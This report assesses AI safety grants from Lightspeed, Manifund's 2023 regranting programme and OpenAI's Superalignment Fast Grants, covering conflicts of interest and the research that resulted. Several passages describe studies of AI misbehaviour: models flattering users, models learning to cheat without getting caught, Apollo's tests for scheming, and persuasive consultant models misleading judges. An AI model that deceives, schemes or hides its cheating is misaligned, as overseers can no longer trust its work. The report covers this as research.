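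A reader of the post raised a more basic problem. The method depends on the autoencoder learning the parent feature first, but it may instead start with whichever feature reduces the error most. Suppose a parent feature appears 30 per cent of the time with strength 2, and its child appears 15 per cent of the time with strength 10. Missing the parent adds 0.3 × 2², or 1.2, to the error, while missing the child adds 0.15 × 10², or 15. The autoencoder would then probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. Experiments would have to show how often real models have features like these, so the method may reduce absorption without eliminating it.

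Later tests on larger models were favourable overall. The scholars programme MATS describes SAEBench, whose makers tested more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Matryoshka versions did slightly worse than others on the usual technical scores but much better at separating concepts. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes versions that other researchers have since released for three of Google's open Gemma models.

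The grant made much less difference than this record suggests. A week after Nabeshima's post, another team, working independently, published the same idea under the same name in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Before the team published, one member told Nabeshima that the method greatly reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B, a far more realistic test than TinyStories. Without the grant, the field would probably have had the method about a week later, with better evidence from the outset.

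The grant still has some value after that discount. Two teams reached the same result separately, which makes it more credible. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by the two teams, presented the method the following March. The grant may also have helped Nabeshima stay in the field, which a count of papers wouldn't show. Still, judging the grant by the method's later use would credit Lightspeed with something that was about to happen anyway. No comparable rival to Shai's result is on record, so its counterfactual effect could well be larger, although not finding a rival is weaker evidence than finding one.

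### Recipients outside the sample

Three recipients outside the sample still need to be checked in the same way. Lucy Farnik, whose $60,000 interpretability grant was below the cut-off, has also worked on sparse autoencoders. As with Thibodeau, the overlap in subject doesn't show that Lightspeed paid for that work.

The other two grants were larger: an intended total of $713,000 for Orthogonal, including its speculation grant, and $325,800 for the Campos project that became the organisation SaferAI. Together they come to more than half as much as the whole sample, so the results for individuals are a poor guide to Lightspeed's record until someone has followed these two as well. Counting papers would be the wrong test for either, because Orthogonal's grant was for general support and SaferAI's value depends on what the organisation has done since. A follow-up would best start with their own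 statements about their work and finances in 2026, then look at who else funded them and whether they would have continued without the 2023 money.

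## Who chose and who was paid in Manifund's regranting programme

Manifund's website shows who recommended each grant, who received it, what the recipient planned to do and why the regrantor liked the plan. Lightspeed Grants never published this information. Five regrantors controlled more than three-quarters of the total regranting budget, and a single grant accounted for a fifth of the year's grant money.

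### From proposal to payment

The largest grant of 2023 went through all the usual steps. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, was supervising four projects by people outside the company, and the projects were short of money for computing. Eleven people worked on them full time, three from universities and eight from SERI MATS, the scholars programme now called MATS, according to Manifund's *4 different projects*. One project tested whether training on human feedback makes language models flatter their users. Another tested whether a debate between models helps a weaker judge find the right answer. The third was meant to make a model's written reasoning match how it really reaches its answers, and the fourth to find out whether models penalised for cheating learn to cheat without getting caught.

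Perez contacted Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had a regranting budget, and Aschenbrenner gave $200,000. In a public comment on the proposal, Aschenbrenner wrote that he respected Perez, that much of the benefit might come from training junior researchers, and that it was important to get them money for computing quickly. Manifund expected most grants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient and to take less than two weeks after that. People who knew no regrantor could post a proposal in an open call, where regrantors and the public could both fund it. The open call drew 150 projects in 2023.

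Regrantors often explained a grant under four headings: the main points in its favour, their reservations, how they settled on the amount, and any conflicts of interest. Manifund's staff then reviewed the grant. Manifund kept the right to veto any grant but promised to defer strongly to regrantors' judgement, so the staff's review was not a second assessment of the research.

After approval, the money went into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdrew it from there. An award and a payment are therefore separate entries, which helps explain why withdrawals lagged behind awards at the end of the year. For Perez's projects, the log kept by Manifund has two donations of $200,000 and withdrawals of $200,000 and $200,100. (Someone had added $100.)

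Recipients could post updates on the project page. On 24 October, Aschenbrenner posted one from Perez, who reported that two projects had led to conference submissions and that the remaining money would last about six weeks. Aschenbrenner then gave his other $200,000. This was fairly close supervision, and probably unusual, since Manifund saw little contact between most grantmakers and grantees after a grant was made.

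### Sixteen people with budgets

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Budget for each | Up to about $400,000 | About $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4 million | $400,000 |
| Who chose the regrantors | The anonymous donor, "D" | Manifund |
| Source of the money | D | Mainly a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |

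The individual budgets don't add up to the pool totals. Five budgets of $400,000 would total $2 million, so most of the large regrantors must have had less than the maximum. Eleven budgets of $50,000 would total $550,000, but Manifund expected some small regrantors to be inactive or withdraw, and planned for that.

Manifund doesn't define "initiated", but it presumably means that the regrantor found the project or prompted the application. If so, regrantors found or prompted 16 of the year's 54 grants, and most of the others reached them some other way. The figures for grants supported add up to 56, more than the number of grants, because regrantors from both groups often backed the same project.

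D chose well-known people with strong credentials. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume worked at Anthropic and Aschenbrenner at OpenAI. Adam Gleave ran FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety. Hubinger made nine grants, by far the most, and Manifund increased his budget so that he could continue.

Manifund added the small budgets because it thought five regrantors were too few, and used them to take chances on people with little or no grantmaking record, including Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a crypto fund; Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS; and Gavriel Kleinwaks, who worked on reducing biological risk. In *what we're funding (week 1)*, Chen, signing as Austin (2023), counted 15 applications for budgets in the first week, of which Manifund had accepted two. It accepted Renan Araujo partly because his contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America might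 lead to projects that other funders would miss. The other successful applicant was Joel Becker, who had many contacts in effective altruism and was the most profitable forecaster on Manifold.

Manifund sought money to expand the programme from Lightspeed Grants and Open Philanthropy, but both applications failed. The Lightspeed application was for budgets for "5-20 offbeat individuals", including people with no connection to effective altruism, according to Chen's *Manifund Regranting Program*. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) requested $5 million and mentioned a waiting list of qualified regrantors. None of the 2023 regrantors received a fee, whereas the FTX Future Fund had paid its regrantors.

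An anonymous commenter on the launch announcement objected that one of the small budgets, $50,000, had gone to Rachel Weinberg, Chen's wife, who was young and had no record of making grants. Chen replied that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her to build the site, and that he and Weinberg both held budgets so that they would use the product as regrantors did. Another commenter was somewhat sympathetic to the idea that $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for that. Chen and Weinberg were also Manifund's entire staff, so the people who reviewed everyone else's grants were regrantors themselves.

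### What the $2 million includes

Regrantors probably directed between $1.8 million and $1.92 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023, so using the full total overstates regranting by 7 to 14 per cent. About $45,000 of the total went through impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project. Investors buy them early on and get paid if the project later wins a prize. The remaining $2.012 million went out in 54 grants. Members of the public, who had no regranting budgets, gave $95,000 of this, which leaves at most about $1.92 million for regrantors. The two pools combined came to about $1.8 million, some $117,000 less, and Manifund doesn't explain the difference.

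Using the number of projects would be a bigger mistake, because 34 of the 88 funded projects Manifund counted were impact certificates, mostly small forecasting projects. The $2.4 million that Manifund had raised by September isn't a measure of regranting either, because it included $500,000 from the FTX Future Fund for a scheme that let users of Manifold Markets direct money to charities.

Project pages create a similar problem because they stay open to donations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, first withdrew $310,249, but Manifund's log also lists several smaller donations, some from after 2023. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* avoids this by listing the amount from regrantors separately from the total raised. However, it counts each regrantor's contribution to a project as a separate grant, which gives 331 grants to 201 projects over the life of the programme.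 Those counts can't be compared with the 54 grants of 2023, which count each project once however many people funded it.

Technical AI safety was the largest field, with 27 projects and $1.57 million. AI governance received $112,000 for ten projects and biosecurity $97,000 for four. Some projects appear under more than one heading. If all 27 technical projects were grants, they made up half of the grants and 78 per cent of the money, and averaged about $58,000 each, compared with about $16,000 for the rest.

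### The largest safety grants

Grant sizes varied widely around the average. The table lists the five safety grants above $100,000 that Manifund has described, followed by three smaller ones that went to one or two people.

| Recipient | Kind | Regrantors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects supervised by Ethan Perez | Team | Aschenbrenner | $400,000 |
| Apollo Research | Organisation | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | $335,000 |
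| MATS | Organisation | Hume ($150,000), Hubinger; also six public donors | $190,000 |
| Alexander Pan and Nat Li, removing hazardous knowledge from models | Team | Hendrycks | $190,000 |
| Timaeus, developmental interpretability | Team, later an organisation | Hubinger ($100,000), Kidd, Weinberg, Abramovitch | $143,000 |
| Two authors of a paper on agency and disempowerment | Team | Hubinger | $60,000 |
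| Joseph Bloom, interpretability | Person | Abramovitch ($25,000); also one public donor ($25,000) | $50,000 |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, introductory material on learning theory | Person | Gleave | $10,500 |

The amounts for Apollo and Timaeus come from *Regranting in 2026* and include only money from regrantors. The same account dates the grant to Pan and Li to January 2024, but that grant belongs with the 2023 grants because it used up that year's money. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* records that the two researchers had expected $280,000, but Weinberg could approve only the $190,000 left in the regranting pot.

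Perez's projects received a fifth of all the grant money, a quarter of the money for technical safety and more than a quarter of D's pool. The five largest grants total $1,258,000, or 63 per cent of all grant money. The other 22 technical projects received about $312,000, an average of $14,000 each. One person's decision could therefore matter more than dozens of others. Aschenbrenner alone spent about as much as all the small regrantors combined.

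Most of Manifund's money went to teams and organisations, and none of the five largest grants went to one person. Manifund is often described as a way to fund individuals, which may be fair by number of grants. Some of Perez's collaborators may well have been independent researchers, but the $400,000 was for computing and other research expenses rather than stipends. Bloom's grant is a clearer example of funding an individual. He had been working independently for about six months, and the grant paid for six more.

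### Ties between regrantors and recipients

Several regrantors already knew the people they funded. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland, who applied for the Timaeus grant, and knew the work of others on the team. Gleave had mentored Farrugia-Roberts and still worked with him. Hendrycks declared that he would help advise Pan and Li's project.

Other ties were between institutions. Hume recommended MATS partly because Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo, had done research there that helped shape the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Manifund said that Hume and Hubinger both seemed willing to pay for the talent that MATS brought to their company and their field. Kidd, who helped run MATS, was not one of the two regrantors who funded it.

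Aschenbrenner mentioned no earlier work with Perez, but some of the money was for access to OpenAI's models, so part of it may have gone to his own employer, though the sum would have been trivial to the company. When he made the first grant, he was also trying to get more model access through OpenAI to cover some of the need before he committed more money. FAR AI, which Gleave ran, administered the money.

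Supporters of regranting see such ties as a source of useful private knowledge, because a mentor who has watched someone work for months knows things that no application form would reveal. When Hoogland's team applied, it had a research plan and had run a well-attended summit, but it had secured no other funding, according to its proposal to Manifund. A stranger would have had to judge an unfamiliar research programme mostly from its written application. Manifund later made this argument explicitly, saying it was more excited about Hubinger's grants to the researchers he mentored at MATS than about his grant to MATS itself, because large funders already knew the organisation.

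The same ties also look like favouritism. People tend to overrate those they know, and mentors gain some standing when the people they mentored do well. An equally good researcher whom no regrantor had met would have had to get noticed through the open call, and Manifund found that regrantors generally preferred to fund projects they had initiated themselves. Even the attempts to reach people outside these networks relied on introductions. Becker and Araujo set up small scholarships for people from China or with experience of living there, but they invited only nine people, all recommended by a source they trusted.

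The grant to Pan and Li is the hardest to defend on procedure. Part of the proposal is written in the first person by someone who promises to "help advise this project", and Hendrycks then declared that advisory role as his conflict of interest. He therefore seems to have written at least part of the proposal he recommended, and he also approved the budget. He hid none of this, and there is no sign that he stood to gain money. But Weinberg's public comment approving the grant discussed its subject and the money available without mentioning the conflict.

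Manifund wasn't well placed to catch favouritism. It admitted that it found regrantors' decisions very hard to judge because they relied on expertise it lacked. A second funder was a better safeguard. Three regrantors backed Apollo, which had already received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Four regrantors backed Timaeus, but Hubinger recommended it first, and the other three may simply have trusted him. Perez's projects and Pan and Li's project each depended on a single regrantor. Those two grants came to $590,000, or 29 per cent of the year's grant money.

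Regrantors could also step aside when they had a conflict of interest. Becker passed a biosecurity project to Kleinwaks for this reason, and Kleinwaks gave it $41,700. Manifund had already promised in its rules to scrutinise grants more closely when regrantors funded their own projects. It later extended this to projects that a regrantor advises and generally barred regrantors from paying their own salaries. On the form Manifund keeps for a later grant, regrantors are asked to disclose romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family relationships.

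Regrantors would fund people they know under either reading, so the ties alone don't show which is right. A fairer test would compare the results of those grants with the results of grants to strangers. Bloom's may be one of the grants to strangers. Manifund described the grant by citing his public software, his teaching and a recommendation from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, and mentioned no earlier connection between him and Abramovitch.

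## What Manifund's 2023 grants produced

Most published assessments of Manifund's 2023 grants come from Manifund itself, which was asking for donations when it made them. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson assessed six grants for Manifund in 2025 and called the opinions low-confidence. The three grants that Richardson thought were poor fits for regranting all seem to date from later years, so the criticism doesn't apply to the 2023 programme. For *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund had an AI system rank its past grants, then presented six of the best and argued that a few successes can prove a programme's value. The recipients' reports are often more useful because some recipients admit that they missed aims and changed plans.

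| Grant | From regrantors | Promise | Main product | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects supervised by Ethan Perez | $400,000 | Four studies of language models | Two conference submissions by October 2023, and probably a paper on debate | Debate is a research area at Resolution, a new nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Support for a new organisation | Tests for scheming by AI models | About forty staff |
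| Alexander Pan and Nat Li | $190,000 | A way to remove hazardous knowledge from models | A set of 3,600 test questions | In use in research on unlearning |
| Timaeus | $143,200 | A six-month test of developmental interpretability | Papers, software and an organisation | Part of Resolution |
| ChinaTalk | $37,000 | More coverage of China and AI | Articles and podcasts | Five full-time staff |
| Joseph Bloom | $25,000 | Research on models that imitate recorded behaviour | Two research posts, then a software library | Bloom works at the UK AI Security Institute |
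| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | $10,500 | Introductory material on singular learning theory | Unclear | Unclear |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 | A game | A public interpretability site | In use at Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

### Timaeus: studying a network as it forms

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed studying how structure forms in a neural network during training, whereas interpretability researchers usually study the finished network. They suspected that much of this structure appears in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes like water freezing. If so, detecting each transition would let researchers study one new structure at a time.

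In its proposal to Manifund, the team asked for six months to find out whether the idea was viable and planned to measure its output in papers. It promised to finish analysing phase transitions in very small networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions, then do the same for induction heads, a mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in a text. In other networks with known structure, it would detect transitions and sort the weights involved into "state" variables, roughly those that change in a transition, and "control" variables, roughly those that drive it. The team also expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

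The central measurement is the local learning coefficient, written λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models in which many different parameter settings behave the same way. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Take all the settings near the trained one whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero,

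$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

Here c and m are constants. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just u², then v can take any value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's by only 10. A low λ therefore means many parameters can change without affecting the loss. Researchers often treat λ as a measure of the model's complexity.

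Nobody can calculate that volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. The usual estimate starts from the trained parameters w* and takes random steps around them, favouring settings with low loss:

$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

The bracketed term is the average rise in loss over the settings visited. Here n is the number of data samples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the parameters can move freely without raising the loss, the estimate is low.

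In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this estimate while training a small language model with about three million parameters. They divided training into five stages, marking a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure at the same times.

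| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and use of word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads acquired in the third and fourth stages together form a circuit. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, previous-token heads have already marked "Potter" as the word that followed "Harry". An induction head finds that mark and predicts "Potter". The curve for λ revealed both steps without anyone specifying in advance what to look for, which is the main attraction of the approach. A second model, trained on a simple statistical task, also went through five stages, four of which matched changes in what it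 could do.

The result is a correlation, and the researchers wrote that a causal link between λ and the new structures remained to be shown. They also picked the measures of behaviour themselves. In the language model, λ fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so the model became simpler by this measure as it acquired part of a new mechanism, which existing theory doesn't explain.

### What Timaeus delivered on its promise

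In its closing report on Manifund, the team called the project a major success. As evidence, it cited a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues for the very small networks and the experiment above for induction heads. It also admitted that it had not yet classified transitions into state and control variables and that this would take a few more months.

In a progress report, Timaeus (2024) described its findings more cautiously than Manifund later did. The transitions it had found weren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". It predicted that enough structure forms in such stages to make the approach worthwhile, but not that all structure does. Richardson wrote that the key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated, while acknowledging having only a shallow understanding of the research.

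Two of the papers that Timaeus listed were mostly or entirely complete before it launched in October 2023. The regrantors funded Timaeus in August, so their money can have paid for at most the last part of that work. The paper on the five stages is more clearly tied to another programme, Lightspeed Grants. Its acknowledgements include thanks to Lightspeed for supporting Liam Carroll and don't mention Manifund. Carroll is almost certainly the recipient of Lightspeed's $50,900 grant for developmental interpretability. Counting this paper under both programmes would overstate their combined results.

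### Later work and an outside test

By February 2024, Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October, and it paid salaries well below the norm for the field. It had also released a software package for estimating λ. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Filan (2024) discussed a refined version of the measure, which the team had used to find a previously unknown circuit in language models. By the end of 2024, Timaeus had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

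Timaeus returned to Manifund with *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a proposal to extend its funding from six months to about a year. Donors covered only part of the request. According to its report on Manifund, Timaeus then changed its plan and went straight to the last project on its list, a way of testing models based on an understanding of their internals. It partnered with the UK government's AI Security Institute.

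The research has since moved towards susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small shifts in the data. *Patterning* and *Towards Spectroscopy*, both from January 2026, are part of this work.

The most informative outside check came in November 2026 from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether these measurements pick out the parts of a language model that do a particular job. They used Pythia-1B, an open model with 154 saved checkpoints from its training, and the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first identified which 26 of the model's 144 components were involved by interfering with the model and observing what stopped working. Removing the signal that tracks which brackets are open reduced accuracy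 from 61.4 per cent to 14.8 per cent, while removing random signals of the same size barely changed it.

The two methods partly agreed. At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the 144 components much as their importance to the task did, with a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, changes in a simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises around a component tracked changes in its importance, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when Ji and colleagues compared each component with the typical trend for the whole model. Much of the agreement therefore reflects changes across the whole model, and this measure seems better at showing when something changes than where in the model it changes.

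Ji and colleagues also criticised the standard way of estimating λ. At this scale, the method's random steps moved each weight by several times the weight's usual size, which changed the model's predictions. When the steps stayed close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the method's starting assumptions. Some earlier estimates for large models may therefore not describe the area immediately around the trained weights. The test covered one model and one artificial task, so it justifies rechecking those estimates but not discarding them.

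Some researchers with no stake in the grant have viewed the agenda favourably. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, later reviewed Hoogland and colleagues' original post and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field.

### From $143,200 to Resolution

Timaeus became much easier to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. In June 2026, members of Timaeus and of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution, and its founders include Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden from Timaeus.

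Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) then awarded Resolution $160 million. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called this its biggest technical AI safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

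Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this as a return on the 2023 grant. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is about 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, Manifund values its $143,000 at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Using only the $108 million base gives a multiple of 36 and a value of just under $5.2 million, so the grant would not quite repay the whole programme. Manifund chose the 20 per cent share by judgement, and a 10 per cent share would halve the result. The calculation also treats later funders' money as the value of the research. It shows that the regrantors had the skill to spot a team that other funders would come to like, but it provides little evidence about whether AI is safer as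 a result.

Resolution's founders were more modest about the research itself. They described a collection of bets, "all of which could fail". They wrote that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but other work would have to show what behaviour to aim for. They also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. Timaeus was one of those nonprofits, so the alignment techniques it had expected by 2025 had evidently not reached frontier models.

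### The projects supervised by Perez

Within months, the work on the four projects that received $400,000 had changed from what was proposed. In October 2023, Perez reported two conference submissions on Manifund, one on models that flatter their users, as proposed, and another, not in the proposal, that extended training on human feedback to models that handle images. Three of the original projects were still running, and he expected results on debate within about four months.

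*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) appeared in February 2024, on that schedule. Perez is a co-author, and the other authors' affiliations include University College London and MATS, which the proposal had named as sources of collaborators. Perez also listed an affiliation with FAR AI, which administered the grant. The paper is therefore very probably a product of the grant, though this evidence is circumstantial and weaker than an acknowledgement naming Manifund would be.

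People now train models partly by judging their answers, which stops working if the models know much more than the judges. The study addresses this problem through debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Khan and colleagues used difficult questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. To imitate the gap in knowledge, they gave the story to the debaters but not to the judge. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds within strict word limits and could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, a single "consultant" model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked it questions.

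| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | About 92% | At least 89% (expected from an earlier study) |

For the human trial, the researchers recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who did best in a test phase, and used more than a thousand hours of their time. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after talking to a consultant.

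A result that matters more for safety came from making some models more persuasive, for example by generating sixteen arguments and using the one that another model found most convincing. More persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. A consultant has no opponent to expose its false arguments, so greater persuasiveness mostly helped it mislead.

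The experiment tested less than Perez had proposed. He had written that debate was known to help when models could quote a trusted document, but had not been shown to work with free-form arguments alone. He planned to test debate with only free-form arguments, including on mathematical reasoning. The debaters in the published study wrote their own arguments, which was new, but the judges could still rely on verified quotations. The debaters' advantage was also access to a text, whereas a future model's advantage might be in reasoning that judges can't check against quotations.

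Research on debate continued in 2026, and debate is one of the areas Resolution hopes to connect with singular learning theory. Its founders warn that a debate method could have a safe solution in theory that training never reaches in practice. The separate 2023 grants from Aschenbrenner and Hubinger thus supported two lines of work that one organisation now pursues, although Irving's interest in debate long predates both grants.

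### Apollo Research and the hazardous-knowledge test

Pan and Li used their $190,000 to pay consultants to write about 3,600 questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, which became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Researchers use it to test unlearning, which tries to remove a model's dangerous knowledge without damaging its other abilities. A good method should lower the model's score on these questions. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark in its subfield, and Hendrycks considers it a strong example of his grantmaking. Neither opinion is independent, because Manifund funded the work and Hendrycks recommended the grant and advised the project.

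Apollo Research had eight people when it launched in May 2023 and has since grown to around forty. It built early tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Manifund estimates a tenfold return on its $335,000 grant, based on what it believes Apollo raised as a company in 2026. This estimate has the same weakness as the one for Timaeus. Manifund also finds this grant less exciting because other funders had already backed Apollo.

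### Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia and sparse autoencoders

Bloom's grant went less smoothly than Manifund's summaries suggest. Abramovitch and a private donor, Dylan Mavrides, had paid him to study how small models trained on recorded behaviour represent their goals. He and Jay Bailey found and altered such a representation in a model that navigates a simple grid. He and Matthew Watkins then studied how GPT-J, an open language model, encodes the spelling of words that it receives as whole tokens. They could find and edit information about individual letters. But when they deleted a letter, the model often predicted a later letter from the same word, so knowing where a concept was stored hadn't told them what would happen if they changed it.

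In his progress report on Manifund, Bloom wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected and that other researchers' progress might have made some of it redundant. He didn't feel he could claim to have advanced alignment or interpretability much. In its review of 2023, Manifund had said only that he was making good progress.

Bloom asked his two funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. Neel Nanda, his supervisor at MATS, also supported the change. Bloom had to write his own software to train them, and he estimated that training a dozen on a small model cost about $400. The software became SAE Lens, a library that lets other researchers train and examine sparse autoencoders. He also worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its open models. By 2026 he was leading work on model transparency at the UK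 AI Security Institute.

These later successes came from a plan that nobody had funded at the outset, and the regrantor's best decision may have been to let Bloom drop the original one. Manifund shares the credit with Lightspeed Grants, which Bloom reported had given him another six months of funding, and with Nanda, who supervised him throughout the change of direction.

Lucy Farnik made a similar change on a much smaller grant for finding latent goals in models. In her Manifund report, she described major changes from her original proposal and a new interest in using sparse autoencoders to get less noisy results when switching off parts of a model. She was also working under Nanda at MATS. Two recipients with different plans therefore turned to the same technique, probably more because it seemed exciting at the time than because of their funders' judgement.

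Neuronpedia began as a game, and its first funding was $2,500 from Chen. It is now a public site where people can look up a component of a model, see the texts that activate it and read suggested explanations. *Regranting in 2026* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools, and that its later funders included the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bloom and Neuronpedia later worked together, because researchers who train a sparse autoencoder need a way to inspect thousands of latents. Of the grants covered here, Neuronpedia's has the strongest case, for its size, for having produced something that many researchers use.

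The original reason for training sparse autoencoders is weaker than it was. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, which made neurons a poor unit for explaining a network. In November 2026, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron might still contribute one concept in a cookery text and another in a legal one, so sparse autoencoders still have some use. SAE Lens and Nabeshima's Matryoshka method depend on sparse autoencoders and would lose most if researchers moved away from them. Neuronpedia would lose less because its site can also display neurons.

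### Work outside the laboratory

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, ran part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger began to support it. They gave $37,000 over 2023 and 2024, which let ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, spend less time on paid consulting. He also wanted to hire a full-time fellow to cover China and AI safety, but it is unclear whether he did.

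ChinaTalk's newsletter audience grew from 26,000 subscribers at the first grant to 51,000 by the time of Richardson's review. ChinaTalk translated an interview with the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and covered the company before it became major news in the West in January 2025. Richardson praised this coverage as early. This is Manifund's assessment of its own grantee, but readers can check the articles' dates. ChinaTalk's effect on policy is much harder to establish, and subscriber numbers are a poor measure of it.

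A still smaller grant, $7,200 from Becker, paid Rob Long for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious, when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out an outside assessment of the possible welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The grant can't account for all of that, though Long described it as "absolutely clutch".

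Gleave granted $10,500 for introductory resources and a scholarly literature review on singular learning theory, so that newcomers to Timaeus's field would not each have to work through the mathematics alone. It is unclear whether Farrugia-Roberts finished them. He did co-author the paper on the five stages of training and led the writing of its main text. According to its acknowledgements, he worked on part of it as an independent researcher with private sponsors, and later at Timaeus. Some of that sponsorship may have come from Gleave's regranting budget, but Gleave had agreed to fund teaching material, not a research paper.

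## Who received OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and what they published

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of its Superalignment Fast Grant recipients. The best substitute is the 2024 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit, which records 14 of the grants, worth $4.93 million in total, or about half of the $10 million announced. Nearly all of it went to universities. At least four papers credit the programme. One is by researchers whose universities don't appear in the return, so the return is probably incomplete.

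### What OpenAI offered and asked for

Ordinary grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. Student fellowships were $150,000, half of it for computing. OpenAI hoped to pay that half to the student rather than the university, so that the student could decide how to spend it. Students who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant instead. OpenAI also hoped to continue the fellowships beyond the first year if they went well.

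OpenAI was most interested in three research directions. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns whether a capable model can learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform it. The second was interpretability, which might, for example, lead to a lie detector for AI. The third was scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems. OpenAI would also fund research on honesty, resistance to attack, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

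OpenAI asked recipients for quarterly emails and public results. It also promised them some contact with its staff, who planned to hold office hours and invite recipients to a shared Slack workspace.

Shortly before the Fast Grants launched, Collin Burns of the superalignment team mentioned more than $2 million in prizes in a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, according to a note on the talk's transcript. If that money was part of the programme's $10 million, the programme added less than $8 million to what OpenAI had already planned to give.

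### Rebuilding the list from a tax return

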